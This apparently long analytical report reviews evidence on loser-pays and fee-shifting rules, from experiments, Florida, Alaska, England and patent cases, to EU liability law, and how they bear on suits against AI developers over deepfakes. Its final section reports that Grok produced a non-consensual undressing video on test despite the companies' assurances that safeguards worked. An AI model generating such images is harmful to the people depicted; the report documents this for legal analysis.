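In the Lausanne game, every patient who suffered an error had an active claim, and nobody hired a lawyer. *Legal Fees, Cost-Shifting Rules and Litigation* (Gabuthy, Peterle and Tisserand, 2021) studied the steps that game left out, with 192 students in Strasbourg, half of them plaintiffs and half lawyers. Each plaintiff had lost 100, 200 or 300 points and knew the merit of the claim, rated from 0 to 1. Lawyers advertised their fees, plaintiffs decided whether to hire one, and the lawyers then chose an effort level from 1 to 10. Merit and effort counted equally toward the chance of winning. Under the English rule, the loser paid 50 points toward the winner's costs.

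| | Lawyer's average effort | Claims filed | Claims with zero merit filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rule, flat fee | 3.5 | 59% | 31% |
| English rule, flat fee | 2.7 | 57% | 31% |
| American rule, contingency fee | 4.1 | 62% | 38% |
| English rule, contingency fee | 5.3 | 70% | 60% |

Lawyers on a flat fee gained nothing by working harder, so their predicted effort was the minimum of 1, but they put in somewhat more. Lawyers on a contingency fee under the English rule worked hardest and charged the most, about 49% of the award, compared with 35% under the American rule.

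Gabuthy and colleagues think that plaintiffs filed more weak claims in this last group because they expected their lawyers to work harder. If so, the plaintiffs were too optimistic, because at the average share that hired lawyers charged, a claim with zero merit lost money on average even when it was for 300 points and the lawyer worked as hard as the game allowed.

With flat fees, plaintiffs filed 31% of worthless claims under both rules, although the English rule's supporters expect it to discourage weak claims. *English versus American Rule*, a companion paper on the flat-fee groups by the same researchers, nevertheless concluded that the English rule helps screen out weak claims, partly because lawyers put less work into them.

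The 60% figure probably overstates what would happen outside the laboratory. Lawyers in the game could not turn clients away, whereas real lawyers who are paid only when they win have good reason to refuse hopeless cases. Claims against AI developers are also rarely known to be worthless at the start, because courts have settled so little of the law. The experiment did not test how extra claims affect a defendant's level of care, because a computer played the defendant.

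### Do fee rules change settlement?

*Experiments on the Effects of Fee Shifting and Discovery*, by Inglis, McCabe and colleagues, summarises a 1988 experiment by Don Coursey and Linda Stanley in which players settled most often under Rule 68, the federal offer-of-judgment rule, less often under the English rule and least often under the American rule. Plaintiffs also accepted lower offers under Rule 68, which moved money from them to defendants. A few years later, Coughlan and Plott's *An Experimental Analysis of the Structure of Legal Fees* let players choose their legal spending as well. It also found fewer trials under the English rule, but each trial cost so much more that the average dispute became more expensive.

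Inglis and colleagues found no such effect in a 2005 experiment with 128 paid participants. California's version of Rule 68, which can penalise either side for refusing a reasonable offer, produced no more settlements than the American rule. Participants settled more often when both sides had full information about the case, and when the recoverable costs included lawyers' fees. According to a Mercatus Center summary of settlement experiments, lawyers who do not bear the cost of going to court settle less often and for larger amounts, but their clients end up worse off on balance.

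Together with the Lausanne result, this leaves little reason to expect that a loser-pays rule would reliably lead more AI cases to settle. The finding about information matters more here because, if it also holds in AI cases, discovery would encourage settlement as well as produce documents.

### Plaintiffs who want to hurt the other side

The predictions so far assume that people care only about their own money. Mill and Stäbler (2023), in *Spite in Litigation*, tested what happens when some people enjoy the other side's losses. They measured how spiteful each participant was, gave everyone 10 tokens and had them compete in court for a prize of 10 more, under both fee rules. Participants made their court decisions before their settlement decisions, so anger over a failed negotiation could not affect their spending.

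In Mill and Stäbler's model, a plaintiff with an evenly balanced case under the American rule spends 2.5 tokens if she has no spite and 3.75 if each token her opponent loses is worth half a token to her. Under the English rule, she spends all her tokens if the merit of her case is high enough and none otherwise. The same amount of spite lowers that threshold from a third to about 22%.

The more spiteful participants did spend more in court, and the difference was greater under the American rule. They also demanded more in settlement under both rules, although the model predicted that spite would not affect demands under the English rule. Groups with more spite should expect to end up poorer, and under the English rule the loss is largest in weak cases.

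Spite can help lawsuits deter developers. Someone who cares only about money wouldn't spend $100,000 to pursue a $60,000 claim, but a developer can't count on an angry victim to drop it. Mill and Stäbler's participants had not wronged each other, so their results may understate how hard the victim of a sexual deepfake would fight.

### From a pair of students to a company with thousands of claimants

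The finding most likely to hold for an AI developer is that the English rule raises legal spending. Coughlan and Plott, Massenot and colleagues, and Mill and Stäbler all found this in games with different rules, and the reason for it does not depend on the defendant's size. The evidence for the finding about care is much weaker, because it comes from one game at one university and the effect disappeared when the players could settle.

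That game also leaves out victims whom the English rule might deter from suing. If only one injured patient in ten had made a claim, being careful would have saved the doctor about 4 points instead of 42 under the American rule without settlement, and the cheapest care cost 20. At that claim rate, the English rule would have had to make each claim nearly five times as costly to the doctor before any care was worth buying. None of these experiments let the fee rule affect both who sued and how careful the defendant was.

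A company would also think about risk differently. An error in the Lausanne game cost 100 points, about 36 Swiss centimes, and chance decided whether it happened. A developer whose image tool harms 10,000 people can predict its bill fairly closely, so the dislike of risk that may have made students careful would influence it less. An insurer might also pay the claims. The developer's engineers and managers may feel for the victims, as some of the students perhaps did, but the people who decide what to spend on safety are far removed from any individual victim.

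The doctors met a randomly chosen patient in each round and swapped roles at random, so nobody could build a reputation. By contrast, a developer that pays one deepfake victim $60,000 may hear from the lawyers of a thousand others, so it has good reason to spend far more than that on winning the first case, or to settle it confidentially. Bad publicity might instead lead it to fix the product before the second case arrives.

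None of these games included a class action or a victim who never learns of the harm. Every injured patient in the Lausanne game knew who had caused the injury and whether that person had been careful, but most people whose photographs are nudified will never know both.

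## What happened when places changed their fee rules

From 1980 to 1985, Florida made the loser of a medical malpractice case pay the winner's lawyers, then went back to the American rule. Florida comes up in most US debates about loser pays because it handled thousands of claims under both rules. Alaska has long had a weaker loser-pays rule for most civil cases. England moved away from loser pays for injury claims in 2013, and in 2014 the US Supreme Court made it easier to shift fees in patent cases.

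### Florida's doctors change their minds

According to *Rule 82 & Tort Reform* (Rennie, 2012), the Florida Medical Association asked for the fee rule because it expected fewer weak claims. Malpractice insurance premiums were rising, and legislators believed people would think harder before suing if they might have to pay the doctor's legal fees.

The rule turned out to be expensive for doctors. When a patient won, the doctor or hospital owed her lawyers' fees as well as damages. In one case, a trial court awarded $4.4 million in fees on top of a $12.47 million verdict, though an appeals court cut the fees to $1.5 million. When a patient lost, she often had no money to pay the doctor's lawyers, so some people complained that in practice only doctors and hospitals paid the other side's fees. The number of claims also seemed to rise. The association then asked for repeal, and the legislature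 returned to the American rule in October 1985.

An AI developer might have the same experience if most of the people suing it had few savings. It would pay the lawyers of plaintiffs who won and collect little from those who lost.

### What happened to the claims

The economists Edward Snyder and James Hughes published the first analysis in 1990. They used about 8,000 claims that Florida insurers had closed between October 1985 and June 1988, two-thirds of them under the English rule, and added claims from 1975 to 1978. *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (Hughes and Snyder 1995) covers trials and payments. The table shows their main figures, as Helland and Yoon report them. The third row follows from the two above it.

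| | English rule | American rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that plaintiffs dropped | 54% | 44% |
| Remaining claims that settled | 88% | 81% |
| Share of all claims that went to trial | 6% | 11% |
| Trials that plaintiffs won | 22% | 11% |
| Average award to winners, in 1980 dollars | $321,346 | $215,828 |

Multiplying the last two rows shows that an average trial was worth about $69,000 to a plaintiff under the English rule and $25,000 under the American rule. Settlements were also larger under the English rule. Hughes and Snyder concluded that the claims that survived must have been better.

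Rennie notes that Snyder and Hughes left open whether plaintiffs had dropped weak claims or had given up good ones for fear of having to pay the other side's legal fees. Snyder and Hughes also did not find more small judgments, although supporters of the English rule expect it to help people with small, strong claims. Such claims would usually settle, so a count of judgments could easily miss them.

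Defence costs rose by about $13,000 for cases that went to trial and $7,600 for cases that settled, in 1980 dollars. These increases fit the economic models and the laboratory results on legal spending.

### Separating the rule's effect from the mix of cases

These comparisons suffer from a selection effect. If the English rule changes which cases go to trial, the average award can rise even though no plaintiff would have won more. Hughes and Snyder corrected for this with a statistical model that depends on strong assumptions about the data. Helland and Yoon instead worked out how large the distortion could be.

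Helland and Yoon used a Florida archive of 59,573 malpractice claims that insurers closed between 1975 and 1999. They based their estimates on only 3,589 claims under the English rule and 2,414 under the American rule, because it was not always clear which fee rule applied to a claim. The rule normally depended on the date of the injury, but plaintiffs seem to have thought they could influence it by when they filed. Among patients injured in 1984, filings jumped in August and September 1985, just before the English rule ended. Helland and Yoon therefore left out claims that straddled a change in the law, along with all injuries from the year before each change.

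They then assumed that any two sides who would settle under the English rule would also settle under the American rule, which follows from the settlement models described earlier. Of the claims that plaintiffs did not drop, 25.8% went to trial under the English rule and 20.5% under the American rule. On this assumption, about a fifth of the cases tried under the English rule would have settled under the American rule.

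Nobody knows which trials those were, so Helland and Yoon tried both extremes. Suppose there were ten trials under the English rule, two of them extra. Removing the two highest awards gives the lowest possible average for the other eight, and removing the two lowest gives the highest. The true average for the eight must lie in between, and it is the right one to compare with the average for trials under the American rule. For settlements, they removed cases from the American-rule group instead, because that group contains the extra cases.

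| In 2011 dollars | English rule | American rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average trial award | $420,813 to $1,166,449 | $570,414 |
| Median trial award | $334,639 to $685,172 | $225,071 |
| Average settlement | $321,401 | $141,802 to $268,186 |
| Median settlement | $96,741 | $72,680 to $92,441 |

The loser-pays rule may have raised or lowered the average trial award, since the estimated range includes the average under the American rule. The median award rose even at the lowest estimate. The average settlement rose by at least $53,000, and possibly as much as $180,000. Most of that gain went to the largest settlements. The minimum increase was about $4,300 at the median and $482,000 at the 97th percentile, and the increase at the median was small enough to be due to chance. Helland and Yoon could not establish whether defence costs rose.

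Higher settlements could mean that the rule screened out weak claims, but they could also occur without any screening. A hospital that expects to lose will pay more to settle the same claim if losing also means paying the patient's lawyers.

### The disagreement over dropped claims

Snyder and Hughes found that plaintiffs dropped more claims under the English rule (54%) than under the American rule (44%), whereas Helland and Yoon found that they dropped slightly fewer (33% versus 36%). Helland and Yoon's rates are lower partly because they counted only claims that patients had filed in court, and a person who has paid to file is less likely to give up.

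To check, Helland and Yoon returned to the 1985 to 1988 period and included the unfiled claims. The rates rose to 50% under the English rule and 58% under the American rule, so the direction of the difference still did not match Snyder and Hughes's result. Helland and Yoon suspect that claims from the 1970s, all of which Snyder and Hughes had classed as American-rule cases, affected that result. Those data are no longer available.

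The check also has a weakness, because the data end in June 1988. Claims for injuries after October 1985 appear only if they closed in under three years, while English-rule claims could have taken up to eight. If plaintiffs tend to drop claims early, this would inflate the share of claims dropped under the American rule. It is therefore unclear whether the English rule made Florida's patients more likely to drop their claims.

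This matters for the settlement result, which assumes that the rule did not affect drops. When Helland and Yoon relaxed that assumption, they found that the rule could have lowered the average settlement by as much as $111,000 or raised it by as much as $208,000. It still raised the median trial award by at least $68,000. The rise in settlements is therefore less certain than it looks, although the version of the study published in 2017 emphasises it.

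In Snyder and Hughes's data, about 42% of claimants received money under the English rule and 47% under the American rule. In Helland and Yoon's data, the share was about 52% under both. Neither dataset suggests that the English rule helped more patients get compensation.

### Why Florida cannot test deterrence

Helland and Yoon's method works only if the fee rule did not affect who was injured. They acknowledge that in practice they are assuming "that the English rule has no impact on patient safety". If doctors had become more careful after 1980 because losing a case cost more, there would have been fewer injuries, probably of a different kind, and Helland and Yoon would have mistaken that change for an effect on litigation. The best-known data on fee shifting therefore cannot show whether fee shifting makes defendants more careful.

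The earlier studies have the same gap, because an insurer opens a file only when someone makes a claim. A proper test would count injuries whether or not the patient complained, perhaps by reviewing hospital records. It would cover the years before, during and after the experiment, and compare Florida with a state that kept the American rule.

The doctors' campaign for repeal shows that they noticed the cost. A defendant that expects to pay more has a reason to be careful, but also a reason to lobby against the rule. Doctors have liability insurance, and if their premiums don't depend much on their own safety records, higher legal costs may not change how they work. A large AI developer that pays its own claims would bear those costs more directly.

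### Alaska's partial version

Alaska took its fee rule from Oregon law in the nineteenth century and has kept it ever since, now as Rule 82 of its court rules. The loser pays only part of the winner's fees, and the formula favours defendants. A plaintiff who wins money at trial receives an extra 20% of the first $25,000 of the award and 10% of the rest. A defendant who wins at trial receives 30% of its reasonable legal fees.

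In the deepfake case from the section on economic models, the victim sues for $60,000 and spends $100,000, while the company spends $300,000. Under Alaska's rule, winning would bring her an extra $8,500 and losing would cost her another $90,000. At a 60% chance of winning, the suit would leave her $95,000 worse off on average, compared with $64,000 under the American rule and $124,000 under the full English rule. Alaska's rule would be better for her than the American rule only if her chance of winning were above 91%.

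Di Pietro, Carns and Kelley studied the rule for the Alaska Judicial Council, a state body, in *Alaska's English Rule* (1995). They sampled 737 state court files and 339 federal cases, all closed in 1993. They also interviewed judges and asked 161 experienced Anchorage lawyers about 305 recent cases.

Fee awards were rare, appearing in 10% of the state cases and 6% of the federal ones, mainly because most cases settled with each side paying its own lawyers. The median award was $2,240 in state court and $10,854 in federal court. Winners had collected on only 40% of the 57 awards whose outcome the lawyers knew. Some losers were judgment-proof, and some winners gave up the fees as part of a later settlement.

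Only 35% of the lawyers could remember a case in which the rule had significantly influenced a client's decision to file a claim or counterclaim. The rule influenced settlement strategy in 37% of the recent cases. Some plaintiffs accepted less because they feared having to pay the other side's legal fees, while others with strong cases held out for more. Lawyers for insurance companies said they automatically added 10% to the value of a claim.

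The rule mattered most to people of moderate means. A plaintiff with no assets had nothing to lose and a rich one could afford the risk, but someone with a house and some savings might not sue unless her case was strong. More than half the lawyers said the rule did not discourage frivolous claims, which they thought people brought out of principle or emotion. The rule would probably discourage a plaintiff like Molly Kelley.

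In the early 1990s, an employee who lost a wrongful-dismissal case against an oil company owed $152,000 in fees. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the award but called the amount "disturbing," and the case led to a change in the rule. Since 1993, judges have been able to reduce an award that would deter people in a similar position from going to court. Alaska's courts also used to exempt people who sued in the public interest from the usual fee rule. These plaintiffs recovered full fees if they won and paid nothing if they lost, until the legislature abolished the exemption in 2003.

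Because the rule covered nearly every civil case in the state, Di Pietro and colleagues had no control group. Rennie tried to supply one by comparing the federal court in Alaska with 11 others from 1997 to 2010, most of them in western or thinly populated states. Alaska had fewer civil filings per person than the country as a whole, but it did not differ significantly from the comparison group on filings or on other measures, including trials and how long cases took. The test could have missed a modest effect, because Rule 82 does not apply to cases that involve only federal law.

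Neither study measured what Alaskan businesses did to avoid harming people. The nearest thing to evidence is the insurers' extra 10%, which suggests that the rule gives defendants only a slightly stronger reason to be careful. Lawyers still argue about the formula. *The Plaintiff's Plight* (Naiman, 2022) proposes changing it to compensate plaintiffs better.

### England moves to one-way shifting

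Before April 2013, an English claimant could hire a lawyer who charged nothing if the case was lost and added a "success fee" of up to 100% of the ordinary fee if it was won. A claimant who won could recover the ordinary fee, the success fee and the premium for insurance against having to pay the defendant's costs, all from the defendant. The loser was still generally liable for the winner's costs, but many claimants ran little risk under that rule.

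After the 2013 reforms, claimants could no longer recover success fees or, in most cases, insurance premiums from defendants. In return, injury claimants gained the protection from defendants' costs described earlier. The reforms also raised damages for pain and suffering by 10% and capped lawyers' success fees at a quarter of the damages, excluding damages for future losses.

Suppose a claimant wins £20,000 for pain and suffering, her lawyer's ordinary fee is £10,000, the success fee is another £10,000 and the insurance costs £2,000. Under the old system, the defendant paid £42,000 and she kept £20,000. After the reforms, the defendant pays £32,000, and she keeps £16,500 if her lawyer takes the maximum success fee. Defendants therefore pay less when they lose, but they can no longer recover their legal costs from the claimant when they win.

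The government unit that registers injury claims recorded about 1.05 million in the year before the change, 1.02 million in the year after and 980,000 two years later. Medical negligence claims at first rose, from about 16,000 to 18,500. Neither trend isolates the effect of one-way shifting, because the government banned referral fees for injury cases in the same month, and cut the fixed legal fee for small road-accident claims from £1,200 to £500. Claimants also had a reason to sign up with lawyers before the old terms ended.

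A Ministry of Justice review in 2019 concluded that the reforms had reduced the cost of litigation. These figures cover claims and legal bills, so they cannot show whether employers or hospitals became more careful. If they did, it is unlikely to be because losing a lawsuit cost them less.

Evidence from the United States also suggests that one-way fee shifting may not produce many more claims. Rennie describes a study by Stewart Schwab and Theodore Eisenberg of constitutional rights lawsuits in two federal districts. They had predicted that a one-way fee statute would increase filings, but found only "scant evidence" that it had. Fee provisions in deepfake laws may therefore not bring many more victims to court.

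### Patent cases after Octane Fitness

American patent law lets a judge make the loser pay the winner's legal fees in "exceptional cases". Until April 2014, the appeals court for patents usually required the winner to show misconduct, or that the other side's case was both baseless and brought in bad faith. The Supreme Court then held in *Octane Fitness v. ICON Health & Fitness* that a case need only stand out from others, either because one side's position was weak or because a party fought it unreasonably. It also lowered the standard of proof.

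Judges granted a larger share of fee requests after *Octane Fitness*, but the effect on filing is unclear. The number of new patent suits fell from roughly 6,100 in 2013 to 5,000 in 2014, then rose to about 5,800 in 2015. Two months after *Octane Fitness*, the Supreme Court also made many software patents easier to invalidate, which could explain the fall at least as well as the change in fee rules. Since 2012, companies had also been able to challenge patents more cheaply at the patent office.

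The decision was mainly a response to weak suits by patent owners, so it aimed to change how plaintiffs behave. Counts of suits and fee awards do not measure whether companies took more care to avoid infringing. The design of the rule may be more useful for AI cases. A plaintiff with a reasonable but untested theory could lose without paying the other side's fees, while one with a hopeless claim risked having to pay them. An AI developer that fought a strong claim unreasonably would run the same risk.

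### How the two sides use the evidence

*Greater Justice, Lower Cost* (Gryphon 2008), written for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues for loser pays. It cites Florida, where the share of claims dropped rose from 44% to 54% and the share that went to trial halved, and Alaska, where injury suits make up 5% of civil cases, half the national average. Helland and Yoon's later analysis contradicts both Florida figures, and Rennie found nothing unusual about Alaska once he compared it with similar places.

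Gryphon also argues that a loser-pays rule would push businesses to obey the law and so reduce injuries. This claim matters most for AI developers, but she infers it from economic theory, and neither Florida nor Alaska provides evidence for it. Her proposal is more cautious than a full English rule, with a cap on recoverable fees and a market in insurance for plaintiffs. She expects it to do less to discourage weak class actions, because the pressure on defendants in those cases comes from the size of the possible award.

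The Center for Justice & Democracy, a consumer group that defends the right to sue, opposes loser pays. Its *Americans Reject the English Rule ("Loser Pays")* (2025) says that the rule's "sole purpose" is to benefit big corporations, insurers and wrongdoers. It cites Florida's repeal, but that example fits the argument badly because the doctors were the ones who wanted the rule gone. Not all business groups support the rule. The Center quotes the general counsel of the American Tort Reform Association, a lobby group for limits on lawsuits, who told Congress in 2004 that he did not think loser pays could work well in the United States.

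The Center's warning about ordinary people has better support, because Anchorage lawyers described the same fear among clients of moderate means. The Center's most vivid example is the Texas case of Connie Spears, who lost her legs after apparent negligence by emergency doctors. When her case failed, she became liable for the defendants' legal fees. But that liability came from missing a 120-day deadline for expert reports, so her story is mainly about a harsh procedural rule.

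The Center also cites a finding that only about 1% of injuries from medical negligence lead to a claim. Under the assumptions most favorable to the English rule, average settlements in Florida a little more than doubled. Raising the claim rate from 1% to 2.3%, with settlements unchanged, would have cost doctors and hospitals about as much as that increase in settlements.

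## How people sue in countries where the loser pays

Most legal systems outside the United States start from the rule that the loser pays, which Florida tried and abandoned, but none applies it in full. *The Costs and Funding of Civil Litigation* (Christopher Hodges, Stefan Vogenauer and Magdalena Tulibacka, 2010) compared more than thirty jurisdictions and found that nearly all made the loser pay something, but the winner usually recovered less than it had spent. The country reports in Mathias Reimann's *Cost and Fee Allocation in Civil Procedure* (2012) give a similar picture. Japan, for example, makes the loser pay the court's charges but mostly leaves each side to pay its own lawyers, which puts it closer to the American rule than the English one.

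### What a losing claimant would owe

The deepfake victim in the earlier example claims $60,000 and spends $100,000, while the developer spends $300,000. Under a pure English rule, losing would cost her $400,000, including $300,000 owed to the company. In four real loser-pays countries she would owe the company less. In Germany she would owe about one-seventieth of that $300,000.

In Germany, a statute sets lawyers' fees according to the amount in dispute. The loser repays only the statutory fee, even if the winner agreed to pay its lawyers far more. The victim's claim is worth about €52,000 at the exchange rate of March 2026. On the fee scale in force since June 2025, one trial over that amount costs roughly €3,700 for the company's lawyers, €4,400 for hers (the difference is VAT) and €2,300 for the court. If she loses, she pays all three, a little over €10,000, plus the cost of any expert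 the judge appoints. In a case about how an AI model works, the expert could be the largest expense.

English judges decide how much the loser owes after the case ends. Winners commonly recover about two-thirds of what they spent, so the victim might owe the company $200,000 if she loses. Since October 2023, fixed costs have applied to most claims worth up to £100,000, which could cut her bill to tens of thousands. But a judge can exclude a complex case from that scheme, and a new kind of claim about the design of an AI model would be an obvious candidate. She could insure against having to pay the company's costs. Since the 2013 reforms, most claimants who win cannot recover the premium from the defendant, but privacy claimants still can.

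Dutch judges award points for each step in a case, usually one for the written claim and one for the hearing. Each point is worth a fixed sum that rises with the value of the claim. A victim who lost would owe roughly €2,600 for the company's lawyers and €3,000 for its court fee.

In Israel, judges can decide whether the loser pays. Theodore Eisenberg, Talia Fisher and Issi Rosen-Zvi (2013) studied district court judgments in *When Courts Determine Fees in a System with a Loser Pays Norm*. They found that in tort cases, which include most injury claims, judges usually awarded costs to plaintiffs who won and often spared those who lost, which is close to one-way fee shifting. Judges shifted costs more consistently when public companies were involved. A deepfake victim who sued and lost might well owe nothing, but she could not be sure of that beforehand.

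| | Who sets the bill | What she owes the company if she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pure English rule | Nobody, since she repays everything | $300,000 |
| England | The judge, afterwards | About $200,000 |
| Netherlands | A fixed scale | About $6,500 |
| Germany | A fixed scale | About $4,200, plus court fees and experts |
| Israel | The judge, with wide discretion | Often nothing |

A scale that limits what the loser pays also limits what the winner recovers. If the victim won in the Netherlands, she would recover about $5,000 of the $100,000 she had spent. At a 60% chance of winning, the suit would be worth about −$64,000 to her there, the same as under the American rule, and about −$104,000 in England.

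She can do better in Germany because the scale also governs what many lawyers charge their own clients. If a lawyer took her case at the statutory fee, it would be worth about $31,000 to her, or $17,000 if the court also needed a €30,000 expert. But few lawyers would want to argue an untested theory for €3,700 before tax against a company with $300,000 to spend. If she had to pay by the hour, the result would be close to the Dutch one.

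Fixed scales also give the developer less reason to be careful than a pure English rule would. Under the pure rule, a developer that loses this suit is $460,000 worse off than one that wins. The difference is about $327,000 in England and $71,000 in the Netherlands, compared with $60,000 under the American rule.

### Whether loser pays keeps people out of court

Christian Wollschläger's international comparison, published in 1998, counted about 123 civil suits a year for every 1,000 people in Germany, 97 in Israel, 75 in the United States and 64 in England and Wales. These figures are old, courts count cases differently, and a large share of the suits were about unpaid debts. Still, they suggest that a loser-pays rule doesn't by itself keep people from suing. Germany, where the loser's bill is predictable, and Israel, where it is often waived, had more suits than the United States, while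 England and Wales, where it is large and uncertain, had fewer.

Insurance probably explains part of the German figure. Around two in five German households have legal expenses insurance, which pays for the policyholder's lawyer and, if the policyholder loses, the other side's. After Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had cheated on diesel emissions tests, about 400,000 customers used such policies in disputes with carmakers, according to the German insurers' association. Law firms could bring these claims with little separate work on each, because thousands of owners had the same engine and the same complaint.

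A deepfake victim would get less help from this system. Insurers don't cover events that happened before the policy began, and they can refuse cases that seem unlikely to succeed, which might include a first suit against an AI developer. German lawyers can charge contingency fees only in limited circumstances. Legal aid covers a poor claimant's lawyer and court fees, but if she loses, she still has to pay the winner's legal fees.

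### The EU's new product rules

Low legal costs help only victims who have a claim. The revised Product Liability Directive gives some people harmed by AI a stronger claim. EU countries must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and keeps its main principle, strict liability for defective products.

Software, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, now counts as a product. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. It therefore doesn't cover a hobbyist who posts an open-source image model online, but it does cover a company that builds the same model into a paid app.

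The changes to proof may matter more. Most of continental Europe has nothing like American discovery. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose what it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
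- The product breached mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut each presumption. It cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that someone else, such as the user who typed the prompt, also contributed to the harm.

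The main obstacle for a deepfake victim is that the directive covers only certain harms: death, bodily injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of personal files. According to its preamble, invasion of privacy, discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. A woman who found fake nudes of herself could sue under the directive if she developed post-traumatic stress disorder, but not if she was humiliated without becoming ill. If she could sue, she could also claim for distress where her national law allows it.

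She would also have to persuade the court that a tool is defective if it produces such pictures on request. The test is whether the tool is as safe as the public is entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use, including some misuse. Her case seems winnable against a general-purpose image tool with no filter, but the outcome is harder to predict if a determined user got round a filter. The new rules don't cover the images that Grok made in January 2026, because that version was already on the market.

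People who suffer physical harm after following a chatbot's advice fit the list of harms better. But the preamble also states that information is not a product, and developers will probably argue that advice is information.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped the victims whom this one leaves out. It applied to claims in which the victim must prove fault, and it covered harm to fundamental rights, including privacy. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that the company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A victim without a diagnosis therefore has to rely on national tort law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR),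 the EU's privacy law, which allows compensation for distress but includes none of the new presumptions.

### Suing together when the loser pays

Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, which member states have had to apply since June 2023, an approved organisation can sue a company on consumers' behalf for compensation or an injunction. If it loses, the organisation owes the company's costs under national rules, and the consumers normally owe nothing. To get an injunction, it need not prove that anyone lost money or that the company was at fault. Outside investors may fund a compensation claim if they have no conflict of interest, and each country decides whether consumers must opt in. The directive covers the GDPR, among other laws.

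Few organisations have the money to take on that risk. Germany's earlier collective suit, introduced in 2018, let consumer associations ask a court to settle the common questions, after which each consumer had to claim payment alone. Its drafters expected about 450 cases a year, but associations brought fewer than 50 in the five years before Germany replaced it with a version that allows direct payment.

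Since January 2020, a Dutch law known as WAMCA has let a foundation claim damages for every affected Dutch resident who does not opt out. Foundations filed more than 80 cases in the first five years, many of them with outside funding, but very few had led to a payment to the people represented. A foundation that loses usually owes only the modest sums on the Dutch scale for legal costs, but the judge can order up to five times as much if the claim was plainly hopeless.

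England allows opt-out class actions for money only in competition law. By 2025, claimants had applied to bring more than 50 of them. The person leading the case must show that she could pay the defendant's costs if she lost. Those costs can reach millions of pounds, so she needs a funder and usually an insurer before she can start.

In July 2023, the UK Supreme Court made litigation funding much less secure. In a case brought by the truck maker PACCAR, it held that an agreement to pay a funder a share of the damages was a "damages-based agreement", which the law bans in opt-out competition cases. Most existing funding agreements worked this way. Funders rewrote them to take a multiple of the money they had put in, and the Court of Appeal accepted that approach in July 2025. A bill to reverse the PACCAR ruling lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The Civil Justice Council,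 which advises the government, recommended reversing the ruling in June 2025, and in December the government said it would legislate to do so for future agreements.

None of this helps deepfake victims directly, because their claims are not about competition. The UK Supreme Court had already ruled out the most obvious alternative in 2021, when it rejected Richard Lloyd's claim against Google on behalf of about 4 million iPhone users. Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, had sought the same sum for each user over the misuse of their data, without proving what any individual had suffered. After that ruling, English victims of an image tool would probably have to join a suit one by one and prove their own losses.

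### The Dutch order against xAI

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two companies that run the social network X in February 2026. It did not ask for damages, so it did not have to prove thousands of losses or fund claims for them. It worked with the country's Victim Support Fund, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). Offlimits sued because it had concluded that regulators were moving too slowly, Jahangir (2026) reported in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*.

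This account comes from the judgment of Amsterdam's district court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026). At the end of December 2025, X users became able to edit posted photographs with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok then made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The companies restricted the feature several times in January. On 4 February, Offlimits wrote to the companies demanding that they stop Grok from undressing people without their consent, and received no answer.

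Offlimits applied on 19 February for summary proceedings, a fast procedure in which a judge makes a provisional but binding decision. The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March, "categorically" rejecting any suggestion that Grok could still produce such images of real people. Three days later they met Offlimits, then wrote that it had given no details and that they could not verify its claims. That same day, Offlimits got Grok to turn a photograph of a real person into a video of them undressing, and Grok did not check whether the person had consented. Offlimits could find out whether the safeguard worked by testing the product, while a plaintiff in an American case might have spent a year in discovery to learn the same thing.

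The companies argued that Offlimits had no right to sue because it had not tried hard enough to negotiate. The judge disagreed because the companies had ignored Offlimits' letter. Dutch law sets lighter requirements for organisations that sue in the public interest, and the judge applied them partly because Offlimits claimed no damages. So Offlimits did not have to name any victims or show how many people supported it.

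The companies' defence on the substance was inconsistent. They told the court that Grok could not produce sexual images of children, but also that no one could guarantee full compliance. They described safeguards for the website and for Grok within X, but apparently not for the separate app. They had repeated Offlimits' prompts and found that Grok within X refused them, but the judge did not consider this enough to remove the doubt.

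They also argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge did not decide whether xAI was liable for the images alongside its users. An injunction did not depend on liability, and xAI was the right party to order to prevent the images because it controls what Grok can do. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, reads the ruling as requiring both X and xAI to prevent unlawful output even though other people write the prompts. In a damages claim, the court would have had to decide whether xAI was liable.

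On 26 March, five weeks after Offlimits applied, the judge prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. The order also covers child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands, and bars the two X companies from offering Grok on the platform while xAI is in breach. All three companies must confirm in writing how they have complied. A company owes Offlimits €100,000 for each day it breaches the order, up to €10 million each, or €30 million in total.

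The companies also had to pay Offlimits' legal costs, which came to €2,226.57 on the Dutch scale, including €1,177 for lawyers. Two lawyers represented Offlimits at the hearing, so its actual legal bill was almost certainly many times larger, and Offlimits or its backers must have paid the rest. If it had lost, it would have owed about €2,000 on the same scale. Under Dutch law, it could also owe compensation if it enforces the provisional order and a higher court later overturns it.

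Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban in effect applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. The order protects only Dutch residents, but the argument is partly convincing. Blocking Dutch users would not be enough, since someone in Texas can upload a picture of a woman in Utrecht. The surest way for xAI to comply would be to refuse such requests from everyone.

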